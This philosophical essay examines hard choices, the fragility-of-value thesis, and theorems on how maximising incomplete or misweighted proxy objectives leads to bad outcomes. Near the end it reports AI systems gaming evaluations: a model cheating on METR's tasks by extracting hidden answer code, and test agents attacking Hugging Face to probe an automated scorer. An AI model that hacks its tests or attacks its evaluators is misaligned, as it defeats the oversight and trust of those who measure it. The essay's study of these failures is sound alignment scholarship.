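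If a hiring system rated two very different candidates as on a par, it would pass the choice to the hiring committee. The committee would discuss which values matter most for the job, and its answer would affect how the system ranked later candidates. The common practice is instead to adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. Chang criticised this practice in a talk that Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI summarised in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. On Chang's view, people facing a hard choice may have no existing weight for the engineer to find, and they settle the choice by committing to one option.

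Chang's team includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the logician Kit Fine, and has funding from a British government programme on AI safety. It is also developing an app that would use a language model to help people with their own hard choices. The project was planned to last one year and to use simplified "toy" models, so it can show at most that the idea can work on a small scale.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) treats the problem underlying hard choices as one of vagueness rather than parity. Chang objects that we may settle a vague case by making the word more precise in whichever way we like. We could stipulate whether a minibus counts as a bus, but it would be strange to decide by stipulation whom to marry.

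Wang agrees with Chang that present systems can't identify hard choices but doubts that they should always stop at one. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous. People have also used ordinary programs to make decisions for decades without expecting them to detect incomparability. Wang adds that Chang overlooks language models, which can already describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang thinks the model is only predicting what people would say, because it isn't weighing objectives of its own and its developers settled the trade-offs with a single score during training.

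An AI could also resolve hard choices itself by changing its objectives until it preferred one of the options. Wang points out that people do something like this when they reconsider their priorities. But designers who worry about AI systems acquiring the wrong goals have a good reason not to let those systems rewrite their own goals, even within limits.

### The threat of exploitation

Defenders of completeness argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose Leila has A+ and somebody offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer either, so she agrees. The same person then offers to swap B for A, and she agrees again because she doesn't prefer either of these. She now has A, which is worse than the A+ she started with, even though nobody deceived her and each swap seemed permissible. A trader could repeat this with other choices and make her worse off each time. An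 agent with a complete and transitive ranking that never accepted a worse option would be safe from this.

The usual answer is that Leila can protect herself without ranking the jobs. She only has to remember the options she has given up and refuse anything worse than one of them. She can still accept or refuse the swap of A+ for B, but if she accepts it, she would then refuse A, because A is worse than A+. If she knows about both offers in advance, she can also reject the plan that ends with A, because she could have kept A+.

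A drawback of the rule is that an AI following it would need a reliable record of its past choices. The AI would also behave more and more as though its ranking were complete. Someone who saw Leila take B over A+ and then refuse A might conclude that she had preferred B all along. If, when she took B, she made a commitment of the kind Chang describes, she would prefer B from then on and have her own reason to refuse the second swap. But if she merely drifted into taking B, the apparent ranking would reflect only the order of the offers.

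## What the fragility thesis adds

If the programmer of Leila's AI gets her taste in work exactly right but forgets to mention her family, the AI will recommend whichever job is most interesting. Leila may be annoyed, but she will probably still enjoy the job. According to the fragility thesis, an omission like this could destroy almost everything of value if the AI were powerful enough.

Yudkowsky set out the thesis in *Value is Fragile*, an essay from 2009. He claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is the work of a goal system that inherits human morals, reliably and in detail. He did not give the whole argument, which he said relied on three-quarters of his earlier blog posts, but the essay contains its main premises:

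1. Some human values are so important that a future without any one of them would be nearly worthless.
2. Most possible minds lack these values, and would not acquire them by becoming more intelligent.
3. A mind with a goal we would call mistaken has no reason to correct it, because it chooses its actions by that goal.
4. Valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them.

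Taken literally, the last premise is false, since the Alps formed without anyone valuing mountains. It is more plausible for a future in which a powerful optimiser uses all the matter it can reach.

Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings unlike us, whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, and he says this is what the future looks like if things go right. But he thinks that wanting such variety is itself a human value, and that a paperclip maximiser would not aim to produce it.

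### Three missing values

Yudkowsky first imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom. He expects it to find one excellent experience and replay it forever.

Yudkowsky thinks that most possible optimisers would not get bored as humans do, even though boredom is useful. He expects that they would explore only while they expected to find something better, and he thinks that wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of human evolution. For example, a woman who has just moved to a city has a good reason to try several restaurants, because the next one may be better than the best so far. But the more she tries, the less likely this becomes, and if she cares only about the quality of each meal, she will end up eating at the same place every night. Most people would still go somewhere else occasionally just for a change.

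How bad the result would be depends on how much a repeated experience is worth. Suppose the future has room for a trillion different experiences, all equally good the first time, and the mind has just one of them a trillion times. If repetitions are worth nothing, the future has a trillionth of the value it could have had. If each repetition is worth 1 per cent of the original, the future has about 1 per cent of that value. A hedonist who thinks the trillionth repetition is as good as the original will say that no value is lost.

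In Yudkowsky's next case, a mind values the feelings that go with achievement but not achievement itself. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become "its own experience machine", the name of Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick argued that we want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them.

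Nozick's conclusion is weaker than the one Yudkowsky needs. Someone who refuses to enter the machine shows that she prefers an ordinary life, but she may still think life in the machine is worth a good deal. She might choose it over dying young. To reach the fragility thesis, we have to add that feelings of achievement are worth almost nothing without the achievement.

Yudkowsky also imagines the reverse, an optimiser that makes genuine discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He admits he does not know whether this is possible. He returned to the worry in 2025, when he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Losing the Future*, a page on the book's website, describes a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machines harvest the energy of every star and nobody is happy about it.

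This is the most persuasive of Yudkowsky's cases, because people who agree on little else can accept it. Hedonists think a world without consciousness is worthless because it contains no pleasure, and Frankena thought a truth that nobody knows has no value in itself. Moore held in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody saw either, but he thought unseen beauty had tiny value compared with the appreciation of beauty.

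The hedonist's agreement also shows that fragility does not require several basic values. She has only one, but if a programmer gave an AI a description of a happy life that left out only consciousness, the AI could produce a universe containing nothing she cared about.

### From missing values to small mistakes

Yudkowsky claimed in 2009 that losing any one of several values would ruin the future, but he did not say this was true of every value. A world whose inhabitants had no taste for adventure, for example, might just be a little duller than ours.

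A later summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, adds a stronger claim. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) says that getting a goal 90 per cent right does not secure 90 per cent of the value. It treats a good enough goal as a threshold to reach, not something to improve 10 per cent at a time. In its example, an alien species shares almost all our values but gets bored much less easily. The aliens might devote most of their computing power to replaying one experience with slightly different pixel colours. By our standards, this would ruin their future, even though they can still get bored.

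Carlsmith quotes an even stronger claim by Yudkowsky, that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value created by an AI following it would fall rapidly. This suggests that almost any small mistake would lose much of the value, which does not follow from the three cases. The AI researcher Katja Grace has objected that the cases are very particular ways of being slightly different from human values. A wrong letter can stop a computer program running but makes hardly any difference to a novel. Yudkowsky's cases show at most that a description of human values cannot leave out certain major parts.

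Carlsmith also considers a version of the thesis that applies to people as well as machines, in which any two agents with slightly different values would each find little of worth in a future the other had optimised. This is roughly because the agents can agree about ordinary outcomes but disagree about the extreme ones a powerful optimiser would reach. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, and that anyone who relies on it needs to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

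All these versions are about the goal an optimiser ends up with, and mistakes made earlier may matter less. MIRI recommends a meta solution, in which the AI works out what people would want on reflection. MIRI thinks two projects that both managed this might get about equally good results, even if the researchers on one were 20 per cent kinder.

### Adding and multiplying

A pluralist can reject every version of the thesis. Suppose there are five basic values, and we score a future from 0 to 1 on each. Whether the future is fragile depends on how we combine the scores.

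| Scores on the five values | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on all five | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

A future that fully realizes four of five basic values but completely lacks the fifth scores 0.8 if we average the five scores and 0 if we multiply them. The number of values is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

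Giving some values more weight than others does not make an average fit the fragility thesis. If consciousness had 95 per cent of the weight, a future without it would score at most 0.05. But Yudkowsky says that several losses would each remove nearly all the value. For the loss of either of two values to remove more than 90 per cent, each would need more than 90 per cent of the weight, and the weights cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Unless a missing value can score far below zero, the fragility thesis requires each value's contribution to depend on the others, as it does when scores are multiplied.

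The people in the earlier example value diamonds and proofs, and always swap one gram of diamond for one proof. If the two take the same resources to make, an AI that had never heard of diamonds could fill the universe with proofs, and these people would lose nothing. But if they valued the number of grams multiplied by the number of proofs, the same universe would be worthless to them. Their goal can be stated briefly in both cases, so fragility does not require complexity.

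Complexity does not guarantee fragility either. A goal that lists a thousand unrelated goods, each hard to define, would be very long. But if the goods have equal weight and we average their scores, leaving one out loses at most a thousandth of the value.

Moore came close to the claim Yudkowsky needs. According to his principle of organic unities, we should not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. A beautiful painting that nobody sees has very little value, and so does being conscious of nothing in particular, but seeing and appreciating the painting may have a great deal. Yudkowsky's last two cases fit this pattern. The feeling of discovery and the discovery itself are worth much more together than the sum of their separate values.

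However, Moore claimed only that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Losing one part could ruin the whole or make hardly any difference, so someone can accept organic unities and still think a future with one flaw would be very good. The fragility thesis also requires a claim about which parts are indispensable, which Yudkowsky provides in his three cases.

Martha Nussbaum's *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) is about luck, so it is not another precedent for the fragility thesis, despite its title. She argues, mainly from Greek tragedy and philosophy, that a good life depends on things nobody fully controls, such as the survival of one's friends and city. A mother who loses her children in a war loses what she values through bad luck, however accurately she could describe it. Yudkowsky worries about an optimiser that achieves exactly what it aims for when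 that aim misdescribes what people value.

### How narrow the target is

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take up the multiplicative idea in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the two.

They then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and do almost anything they like, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this world, which would delight most of us, could still fall below 0.5 because of a single flaw, perhaps one that nobody living there would notice. People might own conscious digital beings as they now own software. They might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban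 most recreational drugs, or fill the world with nearly identical lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim to know which of these would be serious mistakes, but they argue that on many issues no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

To show how single flaws could matter so much, they use a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the expected product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Fewer than 2 per cent of futures score even half that.

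The model illustrates the idea well but is not much evidence for it. Good futures are rare in the model because it multiplies the factors, and whether to multiply them is the question at issue. The factors may not be independent either, since a society wise enough to treat digital beings well would probably also be careful about what it banned. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the future to a life in which everything goes well except for chronic pain. Such a life may be much worse than it could have been, but most people would not call it nearly worthless.

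A separate argument for fragility does not assume that value depends on several factors. Some moral views have no upper limit on value, and on the most plausible of these, twice as many resources can produce twice as much value. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. On other views, value has a limit, and good and bad things count separately. In one natural model of such views, a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars drops below 0.5 if it puts even one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad uses. Many people will take that result as a reason to reject the model rather than to worry about the future.

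Total utilitarianism, which counts only the sum of wellbeing, is one of their main examples of a demanding view, so a monist has as much reason as a pluralist to think the target is narrow. They consider only moral views that can rank every pair of prospects, which they admit is a substantial assumption. This excludes Nagel's view that some options cannot be ranked.

Their conclusion is milder than Yudkowsky's. A future can have less than half the value of the best one and still be wonderful for everybody in it. People can also hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill now thinks that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is between 5 and 10 per cent of what it could be, up from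 his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent.

### Whether ordinary change would be fatal too

The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's book that if small changes in values are so dangerous, AI is not the only thing to worry about. As he reads them, they argue that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want later, in new circumstances, and that joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are too rare to turn up by chance. Hanson replies that natural selection and culture will change our descendants as well, so if the argument worked, it would show that they too will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves.

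Hanson considers two reasons for treating AI as a special case. The first is that AI will change faster than people do, but he expects human culture to change quickly too, and he does not see why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures involved experience. The second is that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes people quite pliable. He also doubts the claims that joy is rare and that training predicts nothing. He does not accept that people can influence an AI only at the start, because there may be a long period in which they react to its behaviour and reward what they like.

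Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that they don't object to change itself. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page on the book's website, they say they care about whatever strange minds humanity might one day build or meet. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Value is Fragile* that we can improve on our present morals, but only by some standard of improvement, which exists only in human brains.

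One commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* defended this position by comparing it to engine design, where most ways of banging iron together do not produce an efficient engine. An engineer can change the design without breaking the engine, the commenter argued, but random changes to the blueprint will make it fail. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI*, a forum reply to an earlier piece by Hanson, similarly argues that parents may reasonably prefer a child who will value friendship to one who will value very large stacks of rocks.

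The comparison with engines works for changes that somebody designs, but nobody designed most of the changes in European values since the Middle Ages. A medieval monk and a present-day atheist would disagree about a lot, yet few atheists think the monk's world was worthless. Hanson's objection therefore has some force against the claim that almost any small change is fatal. A defender could reply that neither the monk nor the atheist had the power to remake the world entirely according to their values.

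Hanson's objection is weaker against the claim about particular omissions. Monks and atheists both get bored, prefer real friends to imaginary ones, and are conscious. Centuries of cultural change have not removed any of these features, but an AI could lack all of them from the start. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares do reason this way, and that they regard changes in human values as minor because culture matters less to them than DNA.

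### People with different values

The problem is harder to dismiss when it concerns people alive today. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as the best experience repeating for ever or everyone living in experience machines. If they still thought so after careful reflection, they would be little better than paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard.

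Even people who seem to agree might want very different universes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want above all to prevent suffering. The two groups can cooperate on many projects, but Carlsmith says that with unlimited power, the first would aim for bliss and the second for nothingness. The classical utilitarians might then split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each regarding the others' galaxies as a waste.

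Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it does not matter which train a passenger takes up to that point. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, Alexander thinks moral theories agree about everyday cases because people designed them all to fit the same everyday judgements.

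Forethought gives another reason not to rely on present agreement. Nearly everyone wants people to be healthy, rich and free, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for, and may find that they disagree. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who start walking from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles.

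People might still converge if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, the distrust has no obvious limit. Someone who could trust only a person with exactly his own values would also have to distrust his future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change his values.

Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would, and he is wary of judging people or AIs by how much we would like the universe they would create as dictators. Human beings have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody has enough power to impose their own. But he does not think a balance of power is enough by itself. A future shared by staple maximisers and thumbtack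 maximisers might be no better than one full of paperclips.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected by comparing AIs to a growing population. Every new person has slightly different values from ours and reduces our share of power, but the reader doubted that any of us would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Adding AIs might likewise leave us no worse off, the reader thought, provided they were not warlike and did not form a coalition against humans. This is a reason not to treat every difference in values as a threat, but it does not address the case of a single AI that can do whatever it likes.

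Berlin's pluralism gives us another reason to doubt that any two agents with slightly different values would find each other's futures nearly worthless. He thought that Machiavelli's proud citizens and humble Christians both pursued genuine human ends. A Christian who agreed with Berlin might be sorry to see a future built entirely on Roman pride, but she could still find much in it to admire. She could not find much to admire in a universe of paperclips. A paperclip maximiser is more like Berlin's imaginary people who worship trees only because trees are made of wood.

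## What happens when an incomplete objective is maximised

A paperclip maximiser pursues something hardly anyone values for its own sake. But an AI whose goal includes only things people want can also do great harm if the goal leaves out something else they value.

Suppose a town has a budget of 12 units to divide between parks, clinics, schools and its river. Each is worth the square root of what the town spends on it, so the first unit of spending does more good than the tenth. The true value of a division is the sum of the four square roots. The best division is 3 units each, which gives 4 × √3, or about 6.93.

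The town then hands the budget to an AI, but the person who writes the AI's proxy objective forgets the river. The AI spends 4 on each of the other three and nothing on the river, for a true value of 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6. The loss is modest, about 13 per cent of the value the town could have had. The result might even be an improvement, since a town that used to spend all 12 on parks was getting only 3.46.

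Now suppose the river's value equals the amount spent on it, and that this amount can go below zero without limit. The AI can sell factories the right to dump waste, and each unit of damage to the river brings in one more unit to spend on everything else.

| River | Parks, clinics and schools | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 each | 5.20 | 8.20 |
| 0 | 4 each | 6 | 6 |
| −36 | 16 each | 12 | −24 |
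| −288 | 100 each | 30 | −258 |

When the river is at minus 36, the AI has 48 to spend on the other three. Its score has doubled from 6 to 12, while the true value has fallen from 6 to minus 24. Doubling the score takes four times as much money, so each further point takes more from the river than the last. The AI has no reason to stop, because its score doesn't include the river. Someone who knew the true values would instead have spent 11.25 on the river, for a true value of 12.75.

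The damage depends on whether the goods share resources, how far the omitted good can fall, and how their values combine. If the river had a budget that nobody could spend on anything else, the AI would have had no reason to touch it. If the river could not fall below zero, the damage would have stopped at the second row. If the town's value were the product of the four amounts instead of their sum, spending nothing on the river would have been enough to reduce that value to zero.

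The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, we may hate the result. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

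Russell qualified his claim with the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is likely to hold when a system pushes the variables in its objective to unusual values, but may not hold if they only have to reach plausible ones. For example, a heating system can keep a house at 20 degrees without affecting the furniture, but if it has to make the house as hot as possible, it will eventually burn it.

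### A theorem about missing attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this pattern into a theorem. In its model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and the human's true utility function is continuous and rises with each of them. A constraint function also rises with each attribute, so any improvement uses up some of the available resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

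The human can change the world only through a robot, and can give the robot a proxy that includes only some of the L attributes. The robot then moves the world gradually from one possible state to another, and in the long run raises the proxy as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route it takes.

They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This isn't always a disaster, as the first version of the town's budget shows.

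The more alarming result requires a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, consider the set of states that the constraint allows and that the human rates at that level or higher. Roughly, the condition is that going far enough in any direction leads out of this set, because the constraint rules out the states there or the human rates them below that level. If this holds for every level, then maximising any incomplete proxy drives true utility down to any chosen level, provided that an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum.

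The proof starts by choosing a utility, such as 5. The set of possible states worth at least 5 to the human is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. But from that state, the robot can still lower an attribute the proxy omits and raise one it includes, which gives a higher proxy score than any state in the set. A robot that keeps raising its proxy score must therefore end up outside the set, where utility is below 5. The same argument works for a utility of minus 5 or minus 5,000.

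The proof does not require the attributes to depend on each other. Its condition can hold when utility is just a sum, for instance if each additional unit of any attribute adds less utility than the last but uses the same amount of resources. An average can support the fragility thesis only if a missing value can score far below zero, which is the case the theorem covers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

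Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the AI shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5. The designers would welcome this, but the AI continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 and the other two are at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The total stops falling there because the constraint uses squares, so a negative amount of diversity would use up resources instead of freeing them. The example therefore illustrates the rise and fall of the total well, but not the unlimited loss.

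The assumption that every attribute takes resources to provide also excludes the common case where the omitted good helps produce the others. If clinics run worse when nurses are tired, an AI whose objective covers only clinics has a reason to let the nurses rest. But as with the happiness maximiser, this protection may not last once the AI is powerful enough to run clinics without nurses.

### Floors and starting points

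Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because the floor on a neglected good may keep people from ending up worse off. In his example, people care about the sum of happiness and beauty, and an AI maximises happiness alone until beauty reaches its floor of zero, which leaves a total of about 4.25. People who started with 3 of each are worse off, but those who started with 2 of each are slightly better off, even though the example satisfies the compactness condition.

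The theorem's assumption is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. When Neth compresses the total of happiness and beauty into a scale from 0 to 1, the AI behaves as before and people rank all states in the same order, but the theorem no longer applies. The restriction is serious because many philosophers think utility has limits.

A weaker conclusion holds despite both objections. If the best possible state contains more than the minimum of some omitted good, an AI that drives every omitted good to its minimum can't reach that state. This doesn't show how much worse the AI's final state will be, or whether people would have been better off without the AI.

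Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish these questions with two reference points. The first is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the AI, and any outcome worth less than that is harmful. The second is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world in a more or less arbitrary arrangement. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but the outcome is still far better than the second point. On their definition, performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first point towards the second, which is roughly how much it undoes of what human activity has achieved.

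By this standard, the town that spent 3 on everything and ended up with an untended river has suffered a loss closer to a broken vase than a catastrophe. The theorem is about the long run, and on its own it doesn't establish whether the AI will do much damage before someone notices.

### Correcting the objective as it goes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to keep the robot from changing the attributes its objective leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But designers would have to prevent changes to many things that nobody has listed. They could try to limit the robot's overall effect on the world, but this would be hard to do reliably.

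Their other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. This works if the robot takes no more than it needs from the attributes the proxy leaves out. People can then safely tell it to improve the attributes that currently matter most to them, let it work for a while, and choose again before it has changed the world enough to change which attributes matter most. If the robot could waste resources, it might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, so the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once.

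Combining the remedies can lead to the best possible result. Suppose the town, in the version with four square roots, spends 9 on parks and 1 each on clinics, schools and the river. Another unit would now do less good for parks than for any of the others. The town tells the AI to divide the money for parks and clinics as well as it can and leave the rest alone, which gives 5 to each of the two. It then has the AI do the same for parks and schools, which gives them 3 each, and finally for clinics and the river, which also get 3 each. The true value rises from 6 to 6.93, although the AI's objective never included more than two goods at once.

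This procedure is rather like the compromises Berlin recommended, which fit a given situation and don't treat any order of priority as final. But it is hard to carry out, because the people in charge must know at each stage which goods they care about most, and the AI must let them change its objective. If they have forgotten that the river matters, they won't name it in the last step.

### How proxies come apart from goals

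A proxy can be bad for reasons other than omitting a good. Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four mechanisms behind the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished in 2018.

- In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is only imperfectly correlated with the goal. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get good players on average, but not the best ones.
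- In *extremal* Goodhart, the correlation breaks down outside the normal range. Some of the very tallest people have medical conditions that make it hard for them to run.
- In *causal* Goodhart, changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Giving the players thicker soles makes them taller but no better at basketball.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody games the proxy. A short player who wants a place in the team might stand on tiptoe when the coach measures him.

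The recommendation website is mainly a case of extremal Goodhart, because revenue and total utility rise together at first and then diverge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal Goodhart involving a reward model, a system trained to predict how good an answer is. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces padded answers.

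None of the four mechanisms has anything to do with how many basic values there are. The coach might care only about winning.

How badly a proxy fails depends partly on the size of its rare mistakes. Suppose a school wants to find its tallest pupil from a list of 10,000 recorded heights. If every measurement is out by a centimetre or so, the pupil at the top of the list will be very tall. But if a clerk has occasionally put the decimal point in the wrong place, the pupil at the top will be someone of ordinary height who is recorded as 17 metres tall. The more of the list the school searches, the more likely it is that the highest number it finds is a typing error.

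*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy as the goal plus an error. If both the goal and the error follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher proxy scores keeps raising the goal. If the goal's variance is four times the error's and the two are independent, about 80 per cent of a very high score comes from the goal and the rest from the error. The correlation between proxy and goal among the highest scores still falls towards zero, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal keeps improving.

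The outcome is worse when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are less rare. If these errors are independent of the goal, and the goal itself has no heavy tail, the goal stops improving as the proxy score rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, so maximising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), likewise found only a very weak effect when errors were normally distributed, and a strong one when the errors' tail was thicker than the goal's.

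### Complete lists with the wrong weights

An objective that includes every good can still be unsafe if it weights them wrongly. In the square-root version of the town's budget, suppose the proxy includes the river but counts parks ten times too heavily. The AI then spends about 11.65 on parks and 0.12 on each of the other goods, for a true value of 4.44. The proxy that left out the river led to a better result, with a true value of 6.

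In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about objectives of this kind, which include everything people care about but trade those things off differently from how people do. If the possible states are bounded, some such objective will lead to an outcome that people rate at or below a given level if and only if they rate at least one Pareto optimal state that low. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

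Cross and colleagues' other results are about objectives that agree with people's values almost everywhere. Suppose two trains approach a junction and an AI sets two switches, giving four possible outcomes. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, a crash, 0. The AI gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash 1. It agrees with people about three-quarters of the outcomes, but it will crash the trains because it rates that outcome highest. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, and an AI could agree with people about all but one of them and still choose the worst. Cross and colleagues show that when outcomes vary continuously, no test that allows even a small amount of disagreement can exclude every objective of this kind.

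These results show only that catastrophic objectives exist. Cross and colleagues admit that the one they construct for the continuous case isn't particularly natural, since it is the true utility function with a thin spike added at the worst possible state. They expect that the most natural objectives that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Their model leaves out which objectives training tends to produce, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a disaster is.

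Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to the complexity thesis because they ask how much information a safe objective needs. They measure this information in bits, and a designer who answers a hundred yes-or-no questions about what she wants supplies at most 100. They describe conditions under which almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe, unless the objective contains an impractically large number of bits about people's preferences.

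They observe that most known cases in which an AI exploited a flaw in its objective have been harmless. In their model, the danger comes from competence. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent one with a random goal would rearrange the world to achieve it. Limiting the AI's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces good results, much as the recommendation website would have done best if the AI had been unable to go beyond 5 each.

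However, the paper's scenarios start from a world that is already fairly good and assume that nearly all of the huge number of other possible outcomes are worth about nothing. Someone who doubts that value is so fragile will doubt this assumption too. The paper is more useful for showing how fragility and complexity combine. If nearly all outcomes are worthless and a capable AI can reach any of them, directing it to a good one takes a lot of information.

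### Systems that pursue a score

Recent AI systems show that a model can satisfy a proxy without achieving the goal it stands for. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

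The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores cheating. The time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a huge margin of error. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

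The 2022 paper on reward models warned that its results might not hold once AI systems were capable enough to manipulate their proxies, and these two cases suggest that some now are. But neither case is evidence that there are several basic moral values. METR wanted working solutions to software tasks and used automated tests as a proxy. Someone who believed that pleasure was the only basic value would have had the same trouble with those tests.

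It isn't clear that an incomplete objective was to blame. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, so in some cases the instructions may have been complete enough and the model didn't follow them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that a failure can come from the specification, what the system learned, how it carried out the task, or a combination of these, and that investigators have to find out which. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot maximises the function it is given, so their theorem covers only failures of specification.

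### Several variables or several values

Neth notes that we can think of the attributes in the theorem as different dimensions of value, which would make the theorem look like one about pluralism. But he adds that the attributes might be aspects of the world that aren't values themselves, or the well-being of different people.

If the town's mayor were a hedonist, she and a pluralist could write the same formula for different reasons. The four goods could even be the same good in four places. For example, if the budget pays for concerts in four villages and the proxy leaves out the fourth, that village will get no concerts.

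So the theorem needs several variables, at least one of which matters and is missing from the proxy, but it doesn't need several basic values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a related failure that also requires only one basic value. In the paper's example, an objective that even slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means can lead to very bad results. Similarly, if a chess program's designer cares only about winning but also gives it a small reward for every move on which it still has its queen, the program might put off checkmate for as long as the rules allow.

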